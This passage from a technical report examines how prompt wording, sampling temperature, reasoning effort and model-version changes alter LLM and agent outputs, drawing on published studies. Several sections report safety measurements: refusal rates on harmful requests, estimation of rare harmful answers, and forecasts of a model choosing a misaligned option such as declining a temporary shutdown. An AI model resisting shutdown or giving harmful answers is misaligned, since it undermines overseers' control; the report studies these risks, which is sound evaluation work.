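Readers can't tell how many prompts the researchers tried before settling on the one they reported. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that nobody expects researchers to report every prompt they tried, which leaves room for both honest error and selective reporting. Choosing the best-scoring prompt can raise the reported accuracy substantially. If the accuracies of equivalent wordings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of ten will on average be nearly 8 points above the mean.

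Changing the prompt format can also change which of two models scores higher. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats, looking for cases where one model led by at least two points under the first format and trailed by at least two under the second. This happened 14% of the time for LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B.

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of performance across a sample of prompt formats. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a standard script that fixes the order and content of the prompt. They also propose adding the model's earlier labels to the context, which is meant to weaken the influence of any single phrase. A script makes studies easier to compare, but each result still comes from one wording.

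A company that uses a single fixed prompt mostly needs to know that this prompt works. Sclar and colleagues accept one format as sufficient in that case, at least until the prompt or the model changes.

### The 76-point result and the reply to it

Sclar and colleagues' best-known finding is that formatting alone could change accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That figure is for LLaMA-2-13B, one of several models from 2022 and 2023 that they tested on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, with 320 formats, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. The 76-point figure is an extreme case, and newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

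In one example, LLaMA-2-7B had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised its accuracy from 4% to 83%. The model could evidently do the task, and since random guessing would have scored about 25%, the colons seem to have pushed it toward particular wrong labels.

The scoring method influenced these results. Sclar and colleagues mostly used probability ranking, which counts the valid option with the highest probability as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else. They also tried prefix matching, which requires the output to begin with the expected answer. A single small format change shifted accuracy by at least five points 24% of the time with prefix matching and 11% with probability ranking.

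Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such scoring methods. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers first by conventional methods and then by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

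On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates with probability-based scoring, a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when the judge scored the answers. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a math benchmark whose scoring program recognizes equivalent expressions, conventional scoring was about as stable as the judge's scoring.

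This is strong evidence that the older figures exaggerate how much wording affects average accuracy, but weaker evidence about individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of questions, the answers were all right or all wrong. Agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard, because a 2.6% chance of a change under each template would be enough to lower it to 73%. But Gemma 2's answers were all right or all wrong on only 52% of the hardest science questions.

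### Simulated traders and the European Central Bank

Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate 30 traders reading the transcript of a European Central Bank press conference. The traders differed in their attitudes to risk, biases and styles of interpretation. They forecast interest rates for terms of three months, two years and ten years, and Collodel measured how widely their forecasts differed. Over 293 conferences, this disagreement had a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 with market volatility the next day, depending on the term. The traders used no tools, and a single request produced all 30, so they aren't agents in the sense defined earlier.

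To test robustness, Collodel wrote 15 variations of the prompt and ran each one once on 30 randomly chosen conferences. Ten made minor changes, such as replacing "maximize profit" with "optimize returns" or listing the levels of risk aversion in the opposite order. Five made larger changes, including one in formal academic language and one that emphasized the traders' psychological profiles. Not all the variations are clearly equivalent to the original prompt. "Interest rate policies" is narrower than the original "monetary policy decisions", since central banks also buy bonds. More emphasis on psychology might also reasonably produce more disagreement.

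Collodel summarized the results with a reliability coefficient:

reliability = variance between conferences / (variance between conferences + variance between wordings)

A value of 1 would mean that every wording gave the same disagreement for a given conference. The results were 0.655 for three-month rates, 0.595 for two-year rates and 0.548 for ten-year rates, so 35% to 45% of the variation came from something other than the conference. Collodel calls these results reassuring and treats them as lower bounds, because the model ran at temperature 1 and only once per wording, so the variance between wordings includes chance differences between runs.

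The study's own repeated runs support that reading. When Collodel reran the original prompt unchanged, the reliability of a single run was only about 0.1 to 0.5. If rewording had added much variation beyond chance, reliability across wordings should have been lower than this, but it was higher. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeated runs covered all 293 conferences and the rewordings only 30. Still, these figures don't suggest that the wording had any effect of its own. Running each wording several times would have settled the question.

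The model's output did change when the instructions changed in substance. In a separate experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the prompt repeatedly to improve the output's correlation with market volatility. The first rewrite added an instruction that the traders' disagreement must reflect the ambiguity of the transcript, and the correlation rose from 0.47 to about 0.57. The next rewrite set numerical targets for the disagreement, and the correlation fell below 0.4.

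### Gambling tasks with 15 to 19 variants

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests:

- In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from four decks for 80 rounds and has to learn which two pay best in the long run.
- In the Cambridge Gambling Task, the player sees ten boxes of two types, guesses which type hides a coin, and bets between 5% and 95% of the current score.
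- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches items to cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning.

The model received the outcomes of its earlier choices before making each new one, so this setup is closer to an agent than the simulated traders are. In every test, Li and colleagues rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position couldn't affect the results.

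The robustness tests used only GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version. Each of the two gambling tasks had 19 variants and the card task had 15, with ten runs of each variant, for 530 runs in all. Two variants changed the temperature, four rescaled the scores (in the gambling tasks only), and two moved the game to an economic or medical setting. The remaining 11 gave the model a role, such as a child, an elderly person or a risk-taker, so no variant only reworded the original instructions.

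Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's decision patterns stayed qualitatively the same. In the Iowa task, it preferred the same one of the two good decks in all 19 variants. In the card task, it always made more errors by sticking to an old rule than by choosing at random. In the Cambridge task, it hardly adjusted its bets to the odds in any variant. But its habit of always choosing the more common type of box did not hold in the economic and medical versions.

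This exception deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because those two variants changed the story but not the decision problem, so they come closest to a test of robustness to wording. The risk-taking and risk-averse roles, by contrast, should change how much a player bets, and a model that bet the same amount under both would be ignoring an instruction.

The standard of "qualitatively the same" is also loose. In the main experiment, GPT-4o chose its preferred deck in 44% of the last ten rounds and the other good deck in 27%. A variant that split 36% to 35% would count as the same pattern, although many individual choices would have changed. The study therefore shows that broad tendencies persisted in most of the variants, but it can't show how often individual choices flipped.

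### Agents that act through tools

The argument by Hua and colleagues applies only partly to agents. Some agent benchmarks do score by rigid matching. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, in which rewording requests and modifying the set of tools reduced scores by 13% to 19%. In many of the errors, the agent's parameter value did not match the expected one. If the real tool would have accepted either value, such an error is an artifact of the scoring.

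But strict matching is often part of the agent itself, and then its failures are the agent's failures. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, some versions of the agent included a gate, a software check on which steps the agent could carry out. Rewording the requests lowered the scores of only these versions. The program that matched requests to steps made most of its errors on one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition," which it took to mean a neighboring step instead of the main equipment order. A judge that understood the phrase would have hidden a fault that users would encounter.

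The household experiment that Kim and colleagues published in November 2026 avoids the problem of answer matching because it measures whether the agent completes the task. It used 29 types of paraphrase and 6,554 reworded instructions. The agents included general models and small Qwen2.5 models trained further on household tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards success.

| Agent (2026 test) | Success, original wording | Success, paraphrases |
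|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 24B | 80.7% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82.1% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with GiGPO | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with PPO | 86.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained with GRPO | 75.8% | 50.9% |

Across all the models, success rates fell by between 21% and 52% of their original level. Replacing an object's name with a synonym caused most of the drop, while adding a word, as in "hardcover book", made little difference. When the specially trained agents could see the target object, they took it more than 90% of the time under its original name and only 20% to 56% of the time under a synonym. An agent asked for a "novel" has to decide whether the book in front of it is the target or whether a better match is in a drawer it hasn't opened. Training used fixed instruction templates, which probably made these agents depend on exact names.

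Kim and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the agents. Their software compares the object names in the request with those the agent has seen so far. Once a match seems likely enough, it replaces the name in the request with the simulation's name for the object. This raised the GiGPO agent's success rate from 61.8% to 77.4%.

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues found much smaller effects of rewording. They tested 21 models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters plus OpenAI's o4-mini, on 199 tasks that each required a tool call. Typing errors and paraphrases of the request or the tool descriptions reduced average accuracy by less than 5 points in every model. The margins of error were about 7 points, so the true effect could be zero. But these figures compare averages, so they don't show how many individual calls changed.

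The two results are compatible. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the model could see every available tool at once, whereas the household agents had to explore. Rabanser and colleagues found that sensitivity to paraphrase varied widely between models and tasks, and they suggest that paraphrasing does less harm when few actions are valid. A triage agent with three tools and three labels may therefore be less sensitive to wording than an agent that searches the web, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

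Tool names and descriptions had a much larger effect. Zhou and colleagues gave the models a similar but wrong tool alongside the right one, with misleading descriptions. In some versions, they also added a suffix such as "_Fast" to the wrong tool's name. Accuracy fell by about 40 points on average, and the most common error was to choose the tool whose name suggested efficiency, even when its description listed a higher cost. The fall was largest when they also abbreviated the right tool's name. The models faced a competing tool and misleading text as well as changed names, so renaming alone doesn't explain the fall. But a developer who adds a second, similarly named tool to a working agent could create much the same situation without changing the prompt.

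## Changing the sampling settings

A company might lower an agent's temperature to make its decisions steadier, or raise its reasoning effort to make them more accurate. Either change can alter the agent's decisions even if the model, prompt and task stay the same.

### One token at different temperatures

A triage agent that handles an alert by choosing a single token might, at temperature 1, give "escalate" a probability of 60% and "dismiss" 40%, a ratio of 1.5. Sampling at temperature T raises this ratio to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5, the ratio is 2.25, and the probabilities are 69% and 31%. At temperature zero, the agent escalates the alert every time.

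| Chance of "escalate" at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | At 0.2 | At zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 55% | 100% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
| 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Temperature zero gives the same result for all three alerts, so it shows which decision the agent prefers but not how close the alternatives were in probability. Lowering the temperature also hides rare decisions. An action with a probability of one in 1,000 at temperature 1 has a probability of about one in a million at 0.5 and never occurs at zero.

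### When the model reasons first

This arithmetic applies to each token separately, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a label. By then the reasoning has often almost entirely determined the label, so temperature mainly affects which line of reasoning the model follows.

In the earlier example, the agent's most likely opening (probability 0.4) leads to "dismiss" and the other two (0.3 each) lead to "escalate". The agent escalates in 60% of runs at temperature 1 and in none at temperature 0. At 0.5 it escalates in 53% of runs, not the 69% that the one-token formula would predict, and at 0.25 it escalates in 39%.

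A low temperature can also make the reasoning worse. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or degrade performance.

### Sixty thousand coding runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest experiment on temperature and repeated agent runs. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issices in which automated tests check the agent's fix. It tested six agents, made by combining each of three open models from 2025 with each of two scaffolds, the programs that run the agent's loop and supply its tools. Each agent attempted the whole benchmark ten times at its model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the average score, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage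 points.

| Model and scaffold (2026 test) | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
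| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

With identical settings, an agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points for three of the six agents, and for no agent was it smaller than at the recommended temperature. Each standard deviation comes from only ten runs, so the individual increases could be due to chance. But the results show no sign that temperature zero made the scores more repeatable.

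Individual outcomes also changed more often than the scores suggest. If outcomes on different tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks means two runs have different outcomes on about 110 of them, with most of these differences canceling out in the overall score. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five runs but only 15.5% in all five.

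Setting the temperature to zero made runs diverge only slightly later. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The runs had the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run looked in a single file and inserted the method in a place that broke the program. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

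The effect on average scores depended on the model. At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview's average fell by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other, while the other agents' averages moved by at most 1.6 points. DeepSWE-preview's scores were no more repeatable at that setting, and it solved at least a third fewer tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to detect a difference between two agents or settings, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level:

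runs of each = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Many published improvements are two or three points and come from a single run.

### Refusals at different temperatures

Temperature zero made decisions steadier in an experiment on whether models refuse harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 such requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. On average, the five labels were not unanimous for 7.8% of requests at temperature zero, 13.9% at 0.3, 16.8% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1.0.

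These were single answers of at most 512 tokens. Models often refuse in their first few words, which probably leaves less room for divergence than a long coding task does.

Some of the remaining variation at temperature zero came from the judge, Haiku, which ran at its default temperature. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the labels differed across the five runs on 81 requests, and on at least nine of these the model had written exactly the same text every time. An evaluator who fixes the agent's settings should also fix the judge's, or use a rule that needs no judge.

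The changes were concentrated in ambiguous cases. A separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B pooled all 20 runs of each request. For 89% of copyright requests, the most common label appeared in fewer than 16 of the 20 runs, but this happened for none of the 15 self-harm requests. A triage agent may likewise be consistent on most alerts but inconsistent on borderline ones, and an average across all alerts would not show the difference.

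### Rare decisions

An agent that takes a certain action once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 10% chance of taking it at least once in 100 runs (1 − 0.999^100), so a test of ordinary size will usually miss it.

| How often the agent takes the action | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 2,995 |
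| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 29,956 |

If an action never appears in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. Estimating the rate takes more runs than seeing the action once. Three occurrences in 3,000 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 4,900 to one in 340. For a bank that processes 10,000 alerts a day, that range is about two to 29 such actions daily.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that greedy decoding can miss harmful answers that appear under repeated sampling. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge labeled the answers,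 and with so many samples, even rare mistakes could inflate the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, but some of the 74% may still be false alarms.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the rate of harmful answers from fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if 50 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from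 ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't use it.

Another approach is to extrapolate from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce the behavior, then examined how the highest probability grew with the number of queries. They found that the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−3 among 1,000, the exponent has halved. Continuing to halve it gives a forecast of 10^−1.5, or about 3%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−0.75, or about 18%, for 100,000.

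Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on Claude models from 2024. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the decisions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered two-option questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down, under up to 100,000 different standing instructions. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned option were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where that option had never been the more likely one in the small test, which is where developers most need a forecast.

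The method assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. In most of the experiments, the probability of a fixed answer also comes directly from the model's scores, which takes little compute. But an agent can reach the same decision through too many trajectories to list, so an evaluator would have to estimate each probability from repeated runs.

Evaluators may also want examples of a rare behavior, to see what it looks like. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) tested methods for producing such examples against a billion responses from the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. The behaviors, such as swearing or switching to Chinese, occurred naturally at rates from one in 100,000 to one in 10. No method both used little compute and matched the forms the behavior took in ordinary sampling. Special prompts used little compute but produced unrepresentative examples, and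 training on genuine examples overtook them only after about a million model calls. An agent that misbehaves because an evaluator prompted it to may therefore behave quite differently from one that misbehaves unprompted.

### Top-p and reasoning effort

Temperatures above zero make unlikely tokens rarer or more common, whereas top-p removes them entirely. If a one-token decision has probabilities of 55% for "escalate", 41% for "dismiss" and 4% for "investigate", a top-p of 0.95 removes "investigate", so it will never appear, however many times the agent is run. In a reasoning model, top-p removes unlikely continuations at every step, so its effect on the final decision is as hard to predict as temperature's.

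Developers can't change either setting on many current models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests must omit temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort is "none", a level that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says the model's servers ignore temperature, top-p and top-k. The guide suggests controlling determinism through the thinking level and a fixed response format instead, but neither removes the random draws.

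Reasoning effort is now the main setting left to vary. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists five levels. The default is high for Fable 5.2 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a developer who switches between them without setting a level changes the effort as well as the model. Effort can also change what an agent does. Anthropic observed Fable 5.2 starting other agents to review its own work when it ran coding tasks at higher effort levels.

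More reasoning effort may uncover evidence that justifies a different decision, so an evaluator should check changed decisions against known correct answers before calling them a lack of robustness. Reasoning also counts toward the limit on response length, so a model at high effort can reach the limit before it writes any answer. If the surrounding program then fills in a default label, raising the effort will seem to have changed the agent's judgment.

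### Majority voting

A developer can also run the agent several times and take the most common decision. This vote is more repeatable than a single run but uses several times as much compute. The table shows how often two such votes would agree if the runs are independent and there are two possible decisions.

| Split in single runs | Two single runs agree | Two votes of 3 agree | Two votes of 5 agree | Two votes of 25 agree |
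|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 82% | 95% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 66% | 73% | 97% |
| 60/40 | 52% | 54% | 57% | 74% |

Voting works well when the agent already has a strong preference and poorly on close cases, where it is most needed. In Larsen's data on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the gain was modest: a single label matched the majority of five runs 90.3% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 94.8% of the time. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same five runs that defined the majority.

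A vote reproduces the decision the agent makes most often, whether or not it is correct. If an agent wrongly dismisses an alert in 70% of runs, a majority vote over five runs will dismiss it 84% of the time. The developer should record the vote count as well as the winning decision, because a 3–2 result marks a close case.

Voting protects against a rare wrong decision at the end of a run, but not against a rare harmful action during it. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a wrong decision, a majority vote of three runs will reach that decision about three times in a million. But if the agent might delete a customer's record during a run, using three runs roughly triples the risk. The agents should therefore be unable to change anything until the vote is complete.

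### Designing a sweep

A sweep runs the same tasks at several values of a setting. The evaluator should first confirm that the setting takes effect, because an agent will seem perfectly robust to a setting that the servers ignore.

A bank choosing between low, medium and high effort could run 200 alerts ten times at each level, for a total of 6,000 runs. The prompt, model snapshot and tool results should stay fixed, and the response limit should be high enough for the longest reasoning. Running the levels in random order keeps a change in the provider's servers from being mistaken for an effect of the effort level. A second set of ten runs at the current level would show how much the results differ when the bank has changed nothing.

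Ten runs per level are enough to compare averages over 200 alerts but not to judge most alerts individually. For one alert, reliably distinguishing a 60% escalation rate from 90% takes about 30 runs at each level, and distinguishing 60% from 70% takes about 350. The bank can retest the alerts that seem to change most, using only new runs because the largest differences among 200 alerts will partly be due to chance.

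Rare and costly mistakes need a separate test, with thousands of runs on a few risky alerts. The bank should run this test at the settings it will use in production, because finding no mistakes at temperature zero is weak evidence that the agent will avoid them at temperature 1.

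## Changing the model version

The model behind an agent can change even if the company using it leaves the prompt and settings alone. The provider may point an alias to a new version, retire a snapshot, or change the hardware and software that run the model without changing the model's name. The company may also switch models itself to save money or get better results. Any of these four changes can alter the agent's decisions, but they differ in how well the company can detect, prevent and undo them.

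### Who controls the change

| Event | Can the user see it? | Can the user prevent it? | Can the user reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider points an alias to a new model | Usually, by logging the model name in each response | Yes, by requesting a snapshot | Yes, while the old snapshot is available |
| Provider retires a snapshot | Yes, because requests fail | No | No |
| Provider changes the serving system | Rarely, though a fingerprint may give a hint | No | No |
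| User switches models | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the old model retires |

Some aliases look like version names. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that OpenAI silently updates models with "latest" in their names, such as GPT-5.5-chat-latest.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware controls all four events, because nobody else can withdraw the weights or update the server. Renting the same model from a hosting company gives much less control, because the host can update its software or substitute a compressed copy of the weights. The user can still compare the host's answers with those from the original weights.

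### How much notice users get

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, such as chat versions. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten both periods. During the notice period, the model is marked "deprecated" but still works. After the shutdown date, it no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. The notice can be close to the minimum. For example, OpenAI announced on June 2, 2026 that it would shut down the image model gpt-image-1-mini on December 1.

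Providers also retire the models that agents run on. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post that reproduces an email from OpenAI, lists snapshots due to shut down on July 23, 2026. One is computer-use-preview-2025-03-11, a model for operating a computer, whose shutdown date is about 16 months after the date in its name.

The notice period may be the developer's last chance to test the old and new models side by side. Once the old model is unavailable, the developer can compare the new model only with the old one's stored outputs.

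### Three faults in the serving system

A snapshot fixes the weights, but a fault in the serving system can still change the answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025, none of which involved a new model version.

| Fault | Models affected | Period in 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Claude Sonnet 4 | From August 5; first fix on September 4 | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
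| Misconfigured servers | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, and syntax errors in code |
| An error in the software that finds the most probable tokens | Claude Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; removed from Haiku on September 4 | The most probable token sometimes disappeared |

The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, so greedy decoding chose a different one. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, which led to different tokens being ranked first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a second error in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. This method returned completely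 wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public record of the incident, the company had identified the causes by September 12, 38 days after the first fault began. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

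Small faults are also hard to detect statistically. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and makes them all fail, accuracy on single-request tasks drops by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 cases with 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from sampling variation.

The faults affected some users more than others, because once a request had reached the wrong type of server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Two evaluators who tested the same snapshot in the same week could therefore have accurately reported quite different results.

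The repair may also have changed some outputs. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and noted that this could slightly change which tokens pass the top-p threshold.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known study of changes between versions is now mainly of historical interest. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions at temperature 0.1. The table gives the GPT-4 results from the paper's revised version.

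| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that runs and passes its tests exactly as written | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same code after removing text that is not code | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Exact answers from an agent that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Many readers took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the paper showed a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. They objected that the original coding test checked only whether the output would run as it stood. The June model had started to put formatting marks around its code, so the output would not run even if the code was correct. The revised paper includes a test with these marks removed, and the June model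 did better on it than the March model.

The original prime-number test had a different flaw, since all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both models and both versions of GPT-3.5 were equally bad at the task.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from this balanced set. How each team chose its numbers helps reconcile the two results. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000. More than half of the composites in that range are even and therefore easy to recognize. The March model seems to have recognized easy composites but not hard ones.

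The June model no longer wrote out its reasoning when the prompt asked it to, so its answers averaged 3.9 characters, compared with 638.3 in March. Asking for reasoning had raised the March model's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made almost no difference in June. A developer whose prompt relied on that instruction would have seen accuracy fall, whether or not the model could still do the reasoning.

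With the search agent, by contrast, the earlier version had the formatting problem. The agent needed GPT-4 to write its actions in a set format, which it often failed to do in March. In one example, the model found the right answer, but the surrounding program returned an error because it couldn't read the output. The rise from 1.2% to 37.8% is therefore partly due to a better match between the model's output and the format the program expected. More than 80% of the agent's final answers changed between versions.

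On the medical questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between versions, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Chance explains only part of such differences, at least on an opinion survey that Chen and colleagues also tested. Between versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's survey answers changed, compared with 2.8% and 7.0% when they ran the same version twice.

### Repeating studies months later

In *Replication for Language Models*, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024) ran the same text-labeling tasks over several months with the same models. According to Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, the labels varied enough to affect later estimates and their statistical significance. The language models' results varied more between runs than those of paid human coders, except for a Llama model run on the researchers' own computers, which varied less. This exception suggests that hosting or version changes are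 a likely source of the variation.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera object that the comparison is uneven because it sets several models against a single pool of human workers. A fairer test would also use several pools of workers, for example by using a new group of research assistants each month. That might show that people are less consistent than they appeared, but the models' labels would still vary just as much.

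Other researchers have found much more stability. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (2026) had models estimate the positions of political texts on issues such as immigration and the environment. When the same models repeated the task three months later, their estimates had a correlation above 0.95 with the original ones. Open-weight models gave consistent results too. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a systematic change. If every estimate had moved one point to the left, the correlation would still be 1. A change that only slightly moves a position on a scale can also flip a yes-or-no label near the boundary.

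*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt mentioned earlier to reproduce 18 software engineering studies. Five of the studies would run. The researchers repeated each of these up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and calculated the range in which 95% of results should fall. They partly reproduced the original results of two studies and did not reproduce those of the other three.

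| Experiment | Original result | 95% range when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Translating code from Python, GPT-4 | 79.9% correct | 45.6% to 55.3% |
| Translating code from Go, GPT-4 | 85.5% correct | 50.1% to 54.5% |
| Summarizing Java code, GPT-3.5 Turbo | score of 16.96 | 18.95 to 19.63 |
| Summarizing Python code, GPT-3.5 Turbo | score of 16.38 | 14.51 to 15.49 |
| Finding security flaws, GPT-3.5 | 75.2% precision | 53.1% to 81.5% |

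The summarizing experiment is the most worrying, because its conclusion changed along with its scores. The original study proposed adding facts about the code to the prompt to improve summaries. In the repetition, this still helped slightly with Java but gave worse results than the simpler baseline for Python and PHP.

The security experiment counts as mostly reproduced mainly because its results vary so much. Precision in single runs ranged from 50% to 82%, so almost any plausible original figure would have fallen within that range.

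These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from the model version. The code-translation study named only "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues chose the June 2023 snapshot. They also had to rebuild missing parts of several experiments. At least four of the 18 studies used models that had already been retired. OpenAI has promised that for a pinned snapshot "we won't make changes that impact the outputs", but Angermeir and colleagues couldn't test that promise because too few of the studies had specified a snapshot.

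### When the choice of model changes a finding

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera tested whether a statistical conclusion depends on which model labels the data. They used about 2,900 tweets by members of the US Congress that people had labeled as civil or uncivil. They estimated how much more often Republicans' tweets were uncivil than Democrats', after accounting for each member's gender and chamber. They repeated this calculation, changing only the source of the labels.

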